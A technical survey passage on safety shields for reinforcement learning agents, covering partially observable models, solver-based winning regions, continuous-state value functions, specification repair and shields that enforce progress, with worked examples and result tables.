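Many agents have only partial information about their state. For example, a robot with a short-range sensor may see the same walls in several corridors. The standard model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that several states may share.

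The agent can still keep a list of the states it may be in, called the *belief support*. If the current support is B and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : s′ ∈ post(s, a) for some s ∈ B, and z is a possible observation in s′ }.

The probabilities of the states in the list don't affect whether a policy can win. Junges and colleagues use the result that if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is.

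Their example is a maze with a corridor along the top and three passages leading down from it. The middle passage ends at the goal and the outer two end at unsafe cells. Halfway down, all three look alike. An agent that may be in either outer passage has to go up, move along the corridor to the middle, and then go down. No policy that looks only at the current observation can do this, because the agent must go up at first and down later while seeing the same thing. An agent that tracks its belief support, the list of cells it may be in, can tell the two situations apart, because the list contains the two outer cells at first and only the middle cell later.

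A shield for a POMDP permits an action if every support that could result belongs to the region. Any subset of a winning support is also winning, because the policy for the larger support works for each state in it. But the union of two winning supports may not be winning. If one hidden state requires a left turn and another requires a right turn, the agent can win from either only if it knows which one it is in.

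Checking only the paths between supports can also give a wrong answer. Suppose u and v look alike and the agent has a single action. In u, the action takes the agent to the goal half the time and otherwise leaves it in u. In v, the action has no effect. The support {u, v} has a path to the goal, and its only other successor is {u, v} itself, so the region passes the test for productiveness. But an agent that is actually in v never reaches the goal. Junges and colleagues also tried a method that treats the supports as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and that method would accept this region.

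To rule out such cases, every state in a support must have its own permitted path to the goal. The fairness proof then works as before, but with pairs of an actual state and a support instead of single states. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), which covers computing policies for more general goals, similarly concludes that "belief-support information alone is inadequate" and that the policy must win from all the underlying states.

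### Finding winning supports with a solver

The main obstacle is the number of supports. A group of 60 states that look alike has more than 10¹⁸ non-empty subsets. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them by searching for simple policies with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. (Their formula also contains numbers, so they use an extended kind called an SMT solver.)

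The unknowns are the actions the policy takes after each observation, the states it may reach, and a number called a rank for each state. The formula requires that

- the policy has at least one action for every observation,
- it never reaches an unsafe state,
- if it reaches a state, it also reaches every possible outcome of the actions it takes there, and
- each reached state outside the goal has a possible next state of lower rank.

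The ranks ensure that each state has a path to the goal, so the method rejects {u, v}. When the solver finds a policy, the reached states that look alike form a winning support.

The program then adds this policy as a shortcut, which later policies can follow from any support where the shortcut wins. In the maze, the first search can find a policy that leads from the ends of the corridor to the goal. The second search can then find a policy that starts in the outer passages, goes up, and takes the shortcut. The program repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

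Each round gives a productive winning region, so an engineer can stop early and still have a usable shield. But the method may end before it finds the maximal region, because some supports may need policies with more memory than it allows.

Junges and colleagues tested it on six kinds of grid problem, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table shows one version of each. The older solver-based method finds a single policy and needs settings for memory and path length, which they first searched for by hand.

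| Problem | States | Supports | Region, run to the end | One policy from the start | Older method, best settings | Model checking of supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks: deliver a valuable rock | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | 226 s | Out of time | Out of time |
| Refuel: cross a grid on limited energy | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 s | 2 s | Under 1 s | Out of memory |
| Evade: escape a faster robot | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 s | 576 s | 270 s | Out of time |
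| Avoid: keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | 40 s | 53 s | Out of time |
| Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s | 11 s | 8 s | Out of time |
| Obstacle: cross a maze of traps | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | Under 1 s | 195 s | Out of memory |

The number of supports is a poor predictor of the time needed. Refuel has far more supports than Evade but took 3 seconds, while Evade took 613. For a single policy, the older method was faster on Refuel, Evade and Intercept, but only with settings nobody would know in advance.

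Junges and colleagues report that the regions were maximal in their experiments. The evidence is limited because the comparison requires a model-checking result, and model checking finished on only three of the twelve problems in their results.

### Learning, planning and larger models

Carr and colleagues used these shields to train agents on the same six kinds of problem. The table gives results for REINFORCE, one of the five learning algorithms they tried. It lists the average number of episodes with a safety violation during 5,000 training episodes and after training.

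| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield often sped up learning too, because agents that don't crash have more chances to find the goal. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In Evade, the shield helped much less. A random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without it and 8% with it. This is consistent with the fairness theorem, because the theorem allows any number of steps and the episodes ended after 100.

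Shields also work with programs that plan as they go. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds them to POMCP, a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each action. One version removes forbidden actions only from the choices for the next move. The other also removes them inside the simulations, so that the planner's estimates exclude rewards it could get only by taking forbidden actions later.

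To handle larger models, Sheng and colleagues split a grid into rooms. They first compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal. In a neighbouring room, the local goal is to cross into a state already known to be winning. They prove that the union of these regions is productive, but it can be smaller than the winning region computed for the whole grid. In one example, a robot on a slippery floor has to go back into the previous room before it can pass an obstacle safely, a detour that only the whole-grid calculation finds.

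In three of the nine test problems, the program couldn't compute a shield for the whole model within an hour, but the room-by-room method succeeded. The table gives the average return over ten runs, where reaching the goal is worth 1,000.

| Problem | States | No shield: return | No shield: unsafe visits | Shield on next move: return | Shield in simulations: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
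| Rocks | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks | 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

Neither shielded version visited an unsafe state. But the negative averages suggest that many runs with the simpler version ended without reaching the goal, even though the region is productive.

The planner also estimates the belief support from a sample of states, which can only be an inner approximation. If the sample leaves out a possible state, the shield may permit an action that is unsafe from that state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the simpler version and recommend a large sample. An outer approximation would be safe, because a policy that wins from a set with extra states also wins from the correct set.

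*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) presents a later method that computes a separate shield for each part of a model and permits only the actions that all of them permit. It built a shield for an Intercept problem with 49,235 states in 4,601 seconds, while the ordinary method had not finished after 100,000 seconds. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the sizes they report support a smaller gain. The largest model that the ordinary method finished has 10,368 states, about a fifth as many as the Intercept problem.

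Their theorem covers only safety. Combining shields in this way can remove every path to the goal, for example if one shield permits actions a and c, another permits b and c, and c never leads to the goal. Their procedure also treats crossing into a neighbouring part as a local goal without first checking that the agent can win from there, whereas Sheng and colleagues do check this. In the experiments, 75% of training runs with the combined shields succeeded, compared with 90% for a single shield. After training, both reached 95%.

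### Continuous states

If position, speed or battery charge can take any value, a program can't list the states and has to describe the winning region by a formula or a collection of shapes. Take a drone that is d kilometres from its goal and has e units of charge in a battery that holds 15. At each step it can land or fly up to 1 kilometre in any direction, and each kilometre uses between 1 and 1.2 units, depending on the wind. If the battery runs out, the drone lands safely, so every state is safe, but the drone can guarantee reaching its goal only if e ≥ 1.2d.

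A program might return the smaller region e ≥ 1.5d, an inner approximation. The shield then permits an action only if an outer approximation of the possible next states lies inside this region. If the drone is 8 kilometres from the goal with 13 units of charge, flying 1 kilometre further away could leave it with 11.8 units. The region requires 13.5 units at 9 kilometres, so the shield blocks the flight, although 10.8 would be enough to reach the goal. The drone can still fly towards the goal, because each kilometre uses at most 1.2 units and lowers the required charge by 1.5. The region is therefore productive.

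Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a learning algorithm can approximate such a region from inside. Let ℓ(x) be negative in the goal and positive outside it, and let h(x) be positive in the unsafe set and negative outside it. With f(x, u) for the next state under control u, the value

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ ℓ(x), minᵤ V(f(x, u)) } }

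is negative if the agent can reach the goal without entering the unsafe set on the way.

The trouble is that this equation can have false solutions at dead ends. In the pocket p, the only next state is p itself. With ℓ = 1 and h = −1 there, the equation becomes V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, which is true for every V from −1 to 1. A learning algorithm could settle on −0.5 and count p as winning. Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

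V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ ℓ(x), h(x) } + γ max{ h(x), min{ ℓ(x), minᵤ V(f(x, u)) } }.

Now the only solution in p is V = 1, so p is correctly outside the region.

The first term is never smaller than the maximum that γ multiplies, so discounting can only raise V. The states with negative V therefore form an inner approximation. In the five-state model, if ℓ = h = −1 in g, and s0 and s1 have the same ℓ and h as p, then a state k steps from the goal has V = 1 − 2γᵏ. For γ = 0.7, V is −0.4 in s1 and 0.02 in s0, so the inner approximation is {s1, g}. For γ = 0.8, V is −0.28 in s0, so the inner approximation also includes s0.

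The discounted region is also productive. Outside the goal, the first term is positive, so V(x) can be negative only if some next state has a value below V(x)/γ, which is even further below 0. The value can't keep falling this way forever, so the agent reaches the goal after finitely many steps. These results apply to the exact solution, but a neural network only estimates it, so Hsu and colleagues treat the network as untrusted and check its proposals with a model while the system runs.

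Newer methods for fixed controllers can also supply regions for a shield if the engineer separately proves that the controller avoids the unsafe set. But these regions may not be productive. For example, a program might certify two boxes for the drone, one with distances from 0 to 2 kilometres and one from 8 to 9, both with plenty of charge. Every state in them is winning, but a drone in the outer box can't cross the gap in one step, so the shield never lets it leave. Sidrane and Tumova's BURNS algorithm can produce such gaps because it computes the set for each number of steps directly from the goal. A run that starts in the three-step set may next enter a state outside all the sets.

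One remedy is to let the certified controller take over and finish the run, since the proof covers all of it. Another is to compute each set from the previous one, which leaves no gaps but loses some volume at each step. The regions from the 2026 work on neural Lyapunov functions don't have this problem, because each controller step lowers the function's value, which keeps the system inside the region.

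Fairness needs a different definition here, because a continuous system may never return to exactly the same state. It is enough that from every state in the region, the agent has a probability of at least δ of reaching the goal within n steps. The chance that it has not arrived after k periods of n steps is then at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which tends to 0. In the drone example, the furthest state in the region is 10 kilometres from the goal. If at each step the agent has a probability of at least 0.1 of flying a full kilometre towards the goal, or the remaining distance if that is shorter, then n is 10 and δ is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The drone will almost surely arrive, but this bound guarantees only that the average wait is at most a hundred billion steps.

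## Finding out why a shielded agent misses its goal

A shielded agent may stay safe but never reach its goal because there is no safe route, because the shield blocks a safe route, or because the agent doesn't take a route that the shield permits. The agent often behaves the same way in all three cases, so an engineer needs a proof to tell them apart.

| Cause | What proves it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
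| No safe route exists | An outer approximation of the winning region that leaves out the agent's state | Change the goal, the rules or the machine |
| The shield blocks a safe route | A policy that reaches the goal safely in the real system, or an inner approximation from a finer model that contains the state | Refine the shield's model |
| The agent stalls | A path of permitted actions to the goal from every state the agent can get into | Change the policy or make the shield enforce progress |

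The earlier five-state model can show all three. The agent starts in s0, where action a leads to s1, b leads into the pocket p, and c keeps it in s0. In s1, action a leads to the goal g, while b leads to g or Bad. The correct winning region is {s0, s1, g}.

Suppose the shield's model wrongly lets action a in s1 lead to Bad as well. Then s1 has no safe action left. Since s0's only route to the goal goes through s1, the winning region shrinks to {g} and the goal looks unreachable from s0. If a really could lead to Bad, the calculation would give the same result, and it would be correct. If the model is right but the agent always chooses c, the agent also stays in s0.

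### Which test to run first

The quickest test is to replace the agent with one that picks at random among the permitted actions. If a single run reaches the goal, the shield permits a route from that start. To confirm that the original agent stalls, the engineer must also check that a permitted route remains from every state that agent can reach. If the random agent misses the goal, the test is inconclusive, because the agent may need more time.

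The next step is to compute the winning region twice. The earlier algorithm gives an inner approximation if it uses an outer list of each action's outcomes to check for danger and an inner list to check for progress. Swapping the lists gives an outer approximation, because an action then counts as dangerous only if one of its certain outcomes leaves the region, and counts as progress if it might lead towards the goal. Every winning state passes this looser test, so a state that fails it has no safe route to the goal.

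In the example, suppose the engineer is unsure whether taking a in s1 can lead to Bad. The inner approximation is {g} and the outer one is {s0, s1, g}. The pocket p is outside the outer approximation, so it is certainly a dead end. The states s0 and s1 are undecided only because of the uncertainty about a in s1. As in CEGAR, the engineer can refine only that part of the model.

Trying the action a can prove that the danger is real, since a only has to lead to Bad once. Trying it can prove that a is safe only if a always has the same result, in which case one trial is enough. Otherwise, even if a leads to g in all of 1,000 independent trials, the engineer can only say with 95% confidence that the chance of any other result is below about 0.3%.

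The engineer should test the earlier states of the run as well as the last one. An agent that ends up in p has no safe route to the goal from there, but it had one from s0. In that case the shield is at fault, because it enforces only safety and therefore permitted b.

### Repairing a goal that no policy can reach

If no safe route exists, something in the task has to change. The repair method by Georgescu and colleagues, which weakens a failed assumption and then, if necessary, the requirements, also records what it gave up. It uses specifications in a form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1:

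(startₑ ∧ G stepₑ ∧ GF condₑ) → (startₛ ∧ G stepₛ ∧ GF condₛ).

The left side contains assumptions about the environment (e) and the right side contains guarantees by the system (s). G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF means "again and again, forever". Each side can have several such recurring conditions.

A specification is realizable if some controller can meet the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. A program can decide this in polynomial time for GR(1), but it takes doubly exponential time for the general logic. If the specification is unrealizable, the program returns a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat any controller. The counter-strategy proves that the model has no safe route.

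In the earlier mine-pump example, the program drops the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The counter-strategy then produces both at once, because high water requires the pump to run and methane requires it to stop. Georgescu and colleagues regard pumping in methane as the greater danger, so they keep the methane rule and require pumping only when water is high and there is no methane.

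They also add a liveness goal, that high water must always clear eventually. This goal is unrealizable at first, because methane could stay forever and the pump could then never run. They make it realizable by assuming that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. In their simulation, methane clears with probability 1/4 at each step and returns with probability 1/6, so the assumption holds with probability 1. In a real mine, no finite record could refute the assumption, so a monitor can only warn that the last methane-free period was long ago.

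The table shows how the controllers did once high water and methane could occur together. DQN is a standard learning algorithm, and PPO-Lagrangian is a learning method that penalises violations. Rewards are negative because they consist of costs.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
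| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| DQN, shield repaired while running | −765 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

The repaired shield kept every run within the rules and cost little more than the original shield. The fixed controller obeyed the same rules but cost much more because it can't choose when to pump, for example to use cheap electricity.

The second test uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must never run out of oxygen. The greatest depth is 92 and the submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a trip to the bottom and back takes 46 steps. A full tank holds 64 units of oxygen, which would be enough at one unit per step. In the test, however, the submarine uses two units per step once only 48 units remain, so a full tank lasts 16 + 24 = 40 steps and no policy can reach the bottom and return.

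The program's log of one repair shows that the faster loss began with 48 units left at a depth of 35. The program removed the assumption about the rate, found the specification unrealizable, and then removed two of the goals for rescuing divers. An engineer can see from the log which goals the shield no longer protects.

| Agent, tested with faster oxygen loss | Reward | Runs that never ran out of oxygen |
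|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0 | 0% |
| PPO, original shield | 0 | 0% |
| PPO, shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 100% |
| PPO, shield repaired while running | 58.8 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22.5 | 100% |

Each average comes from five training runs, and the difference between the two repaired shields is within the statistical error. The success rates in both tables measure only whether the agent followed the safety rules, not whether the water cleared or how many divers the submarine rescued.

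Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, fits the observed behaviour, and is never stricter than the old one. They don't prove that the dropped goals are unreachable. Their repaired oxygen rule allows either rate at any oxygen level. Under that rule, a full tank may last only 32 steps, enough for a depth of about 64, although the real tank allows about 80. A diver at 70 would look unreachable even though a safe route exists. Before agreeing to drop a goal, the engineer should check that the real environment can carry out the counter-strategy.

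### Sorting blocked states into safe, unsafe and undecided

For continuous systems, one way to find out whether a shield blocks safe states is to bound a Hamilton–Jacobi value function from both sides. Let ℓ(x) be positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, and let f(x, u) be the next state under control u. The value is the largest solution of

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) }.

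If V(x) is positive, some policy keeps the system out of the failure set forever. (The previous section used the opposite sign for Hsu and colleagues' value.) Programs usually compute V only at the centres of grid cells and ignore the error in between. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Value Functions*, show that a standard toolbox with a coarse grid misses states that it classifies as unsafe with a finer one. They instead compute a lower bound L and an upper bound H for each whole cell s:

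L(s) = min{ lowest ℓ in s, maxᵤ min L(s′) }

H(s) = min{ highest ℓ in s, maxᵤ max H(s′) }.

Here s′ ranges over all cells the system might enter from s under control u. The lower bound L(s) uses the worst of these cells, and the upper bound H(s) uses the best. If L(s) is positive, every state in the cell is safe. If H(s) is zero or negative, every state in it is unsafe. Otherwise the cell is undecided, and the program splits it in half and computes the bounds again.

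Take a balancing robot whose tilt x doubles at each step, after which its motor adds −1, 0 or 1. It falls over if the tilt reaches 4 in either direction. The robot can stay up from a tilt of 1, because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, but any larger tilt keeps growing. With cells 0.4 wide, the bounds give the following verdicts for positive tilts:

| Tilt | Cells 0.4 wide | After splitting the undecided cells |
|---|---|---|
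| 0 to 0.8 | Safe | Safe |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Undecided | Safe |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | Undecided | Unsafe |
| 1.6 to 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A shield has to block undecided cells, so the coarse grid would keep the robot below 0.8. If the robot's task requires a tilt of 0.9, the finer grid proves that the shield was blocking a safe state, but if the task requires 1.3, the shield was correct to block it. The cell that begins at 1.0 contains both a safe state and unsafe ones, so some cell there stays undecided no matter how many times the program splits it.

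The formula that Tabbara and colleagues print is flawed because it multiplies the future value by a discount factor γ below 1. The discount makes the solution unique, but it also prevents any state from having a positive value if every run stays on the grid, because the highest value anywhere would be at most γ times itself. For example, for a system that can stay at ℓ = 1 forever, the equation becomes V = min{1, γV}, whose only solution is 0. Their plots do show safe cells, so the program that produced them presumably differs from the formula.

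Leaving out the discount solves the problem. If the calculation starts from the lowest and highest ℓ in each cell, it reaches the exact bounds and stops after finitely many rounds, because every update picks one of finitely many numbers and never raises a value. With the discount, an unsafe verdict is still correct if the calculation stops after finitely many rounds, because multiplying by γ doesn't change a number's sign. But the exact discounted bound is unreliable, because it can be 0 even for a system that stays safe forever, and 0 counts as unsafe.

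An unsafe verdict also requires the program to try every possible control. If it tried only −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for the robot, it would call a tilt of 0.8 unsafe, although −1 would save the robot. Safe verdicts don't have this problem, since extra controls can only help. Tabbara and colleagues state this condition in their theorem, but their two test systems, a car and an aircraft, don't meet it. Both can turn at any rate between −1 and 1, and the program tries only three rates for the car and five for the aircraft. The cells it plots as unsafe are therefore not proven unsafe for the full range of steering.

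A blocked state may be safe but still be a dead end, so proving it safe doesn't prove that the shield blocked a route to the goal. The engineer can check the rest of the route by working backward from the goal. Starting with the goal cells, the engineer marks each cell where some control leads only to cells already marked. The route exists if the marking reaches the agent's state.

### Shields with a limited view

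A shield can also block safe routes because it has too little information about the current situation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies agents that move on a grid without communicating. Each agent has its own shield, whose only inputs are the cells within a certain radius and the rough direction of the agent's target.

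Suppose two agents stand on either side of an empty cell. They collide only if both enter it, so three of the four combinations of "stay" and "enter" are safe. But each shield must give its agent a list of actions that are safe whatever the other agent picks from its own list. The largest safe pair of lists lets one agent stay or enter and makes the other stay. This rules out the safe combination in which the first agent stays and the second enters, even though the model is exact.

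Yang and Yoshida compare two shields. The conservative one permits only actions that are safe in every situation it treats as possible, so the agents often can't move. The permissive one handles each combination of observations separately, so it removes fewer actions. The table gives results for agents that choose randomly among the permitted actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles.

| Agents | Viewing radius | Shield | Collision | No safe action found | All reached their targets |
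|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Conservative | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Conservative | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

With two agents and a radius of 2, both shields prevented every collision, but the agents reached their targets 18 times as often with the permissive shield as with the conservative one. The conservative shield did worse than no shield. So most of its runs failed because of how it was built, not because the task was too dangerous.

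The permissive shield, by contrast, sometimes can't find any action that is certain to be safe when the agents see too little. For three agents, increasing their sensing radius from 1 to 2 reduced these failures from 41.4% to 2.2% of runs and doubled the share of runs that succeeded. A better sensor can therefore be the right fix for a blocked route.

### When the specification allows some risk

Some specifications allow a small probability of failure, because no policy can rule it out. Shields for these specifications often check each action separately. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a program that computes the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and then follows the safest policy. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a chosen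 threshold. An engineer can use these values to find out which actions the shield blocks on the way to the goal, and what threshold would permit them.

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. If the threshold is 10% and an agent takes two actions that each carry a 6% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that shields cannot always avoid blocking safe policies. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

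For a limit of 50%, the proof uses a robot that enters the left or the right corridor with equal probability. In either corridor, it can drive carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash.

1. A policy that is reckless only on the left crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A shield that permits every safe policy must therefore permit reckless driving on the left.
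2. The same argument applies to a policy that is reckless only on the right.
3. The shield sees only the corridor that the robot has entered, so it can't tell these policies from one that is reckless in both. It must permit that one too, and the robot always crashes.

If the limit is 0, the conflict disappears, because reckless driving in either corridor already breaks the rule. The result therefore doesn't affect the earlier shields that rule out unsafe states completely. With a positive limit, a shield may block a safe route even when its model is exact, so refining the model won't help.

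The engineer can still choose which safe policies the shield permits. Heck and colleagues build a shield step by step from a log of the agent's choices, adding a choice only if the worst permitted policy stays within the limit. Choices added early can therefore rule out later ones. In the example, once the shield permits reckless driving on the left, it can't add the right. An engineer who knows a safe policy that reaches the goal should add its choices first.

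The shield should change only between runs. If it could add a choice during a run, it would permit reckless driving in whichever corridor the robot entered, and every run would end in a crash.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove what looks like the opposite result. Their shield permits only safe policies and, under mild assumptions, every safe policy. The two results are compatible because this shield gets more information. Before each step, the agent has to divide its remaining "violation budget", the probability of failure it may still use, among the possible next states. If the current budget is y, the agent may choose any distribution over actions a and budgets v for which

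average over (a, v) of [ worst-case expected v(next state) ] ≤ y.

In the corridor example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. A policy that is reckless only on the left assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5, and a policy that is reckless only on the right does the reverse. To be reckless in both, the agent would need a budget of 1 on each side, which the shield doesn't allow. The shield now has information about what the agent has planned for the corridor it doesn't enter.

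The formula uses the "worst case" because the shield works with ranges of probabilities estimated from data. Suppose the limit is 55% and the data show only that the robot goes left between 40% and 60% of the time. A policy that is always reckless on the left could crash 60% of the time, so the shield blocks it. If more data narrow the range to 47–53%, the shield permits it. "Every safe policy" therefore means every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and collecting more data can unblock a route.

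### Making a stalled agent move

If the shield permits a route to the goal from every state the agent can reach, the problem is the agent's behaviour. By the fairness theorem, an agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying all permitted actions, which an agent that has learned to choose c in s0 doesn't do. Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield keeps liveness goals achievable without enforcing them.

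The shield can also cause the stall. Pranger and Könighofer let the user decide what replaces a blocked action, and one simple option is to do nothing or brake. If the agent keeps proposing b in s0 and the shield always replaces it with c, the agent never leaves s0. Choosing the replacement at random from the permitted actions avoids this.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that enforces progress. It works with an agent that has already learned its policy and needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities or the agent's rewards. The shield uses a *strategy template*, which sets three kinds of rules:

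- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- The agent may take a *co-live* action only finitely often.
- If the agent keeps returning to the states where a *live group* of actions starts, it must keep taking actions from that group.

In the five-state model, action b is unsafe in s0 and s1 because it can lead out of the winning region. Action a in s0 forms a live group. Action c needs no rule, because the agent may wait in s0 as long as it eventually takes a. The template permits every policy that follows these rules.

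The shield enforces the rules by changing the agent's probabilities. If the policy chooses action a with probability μ(a), the shield first computes a weight:

- 0 if a is unsafe
- μ(a) − γn if a is co-live and the agent has taken it n times
- μ(a) + γn if a belongs to a live group and the agent has visited the group's starting states n times since it last took one of its actions
- μ(a) otherwise.

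The shield replaces negative weights with 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes any action whose share is at or below a threshold θ and rescales what remains. The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the shield pushes the agent towards its goal.

Suppose an agent in s0 chooses c with probability approximately 1. After n visits without action a, the weights are 1 for c and γn for a, so the share of c is 1/(1 + γn). With θ = 0.1, the shield removes c completely once γn reaches 9.

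| γ | Average number of visits to s0 until the agent takes a | Unsuccessful visits after which a is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 90 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9 |

The threshold therefore sets a deadline for taking a, whereas a policy that is merely fair has no deadline. The engineer can also change γ during a run. Anand and colleagues suggest a high value when a robot has to reach the charger because its battery is nearly empty, and a low value when it can concentrate on its other tasks.

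They prove that, from any state in the winning region, the shielded agent meets its specification, either on every run or with probability 1, depending on how the program computes the template. They also prove that, if every state is winning and future rewards count less than immediate ones, the engineer can choose γ and θ to keep the total reward arbitrarily close to the original. For the long-run average reward, the proof covers goals that the agent must visit again and again, and it also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, going to the goal might cut the agent off from its best source of reward.

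Anand and colleagues tested the shield on FactoryBot, in which a robot moves around a grid with randomly placed walls. The robot first learned to collect as much reward as possible. The shield then had to make it visit a separate region repeatedly. They ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each of 383 grids. The rewards were far from the region in 189 grids and close to it in 194.

For comparison, Anand and colleagues made the robot occasionally take random actions. By the fairness theorem, the robot then also reaches the region again and again with probability 1. In practice, it wandered and rarely got there, and more randomness hardly helped. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often. A higher γ led to more visits and less reward, and the reward fell faster when the region was far away. Anand's team couldn't get the programs for the two most similar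 shields, so the experiment doesn't show whether this shield is better than those two.

Anand and colleagues also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander. The lander had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, a failure that a safety shield can't correct. With the new shield, it had to land on the pad. They provide recordings of this test but report no success rates.

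The lander's position and speed are continuous, so the shield used a grid as a simplified model. The guarantees apply to a model with the correct transitions, but a grid may contain steps that the real lander can't make. For example, if the five-state model wrongly included a step from p to g, the template could treat b in s0 as a way to the goal, and the shield would push the agent into the pocket. Anand and colleagues write that removing the need for an exact model will require abstractions that are outer for safety and inner for liveness, and that still allow the shield's interference to be measured, which they leave to future work.
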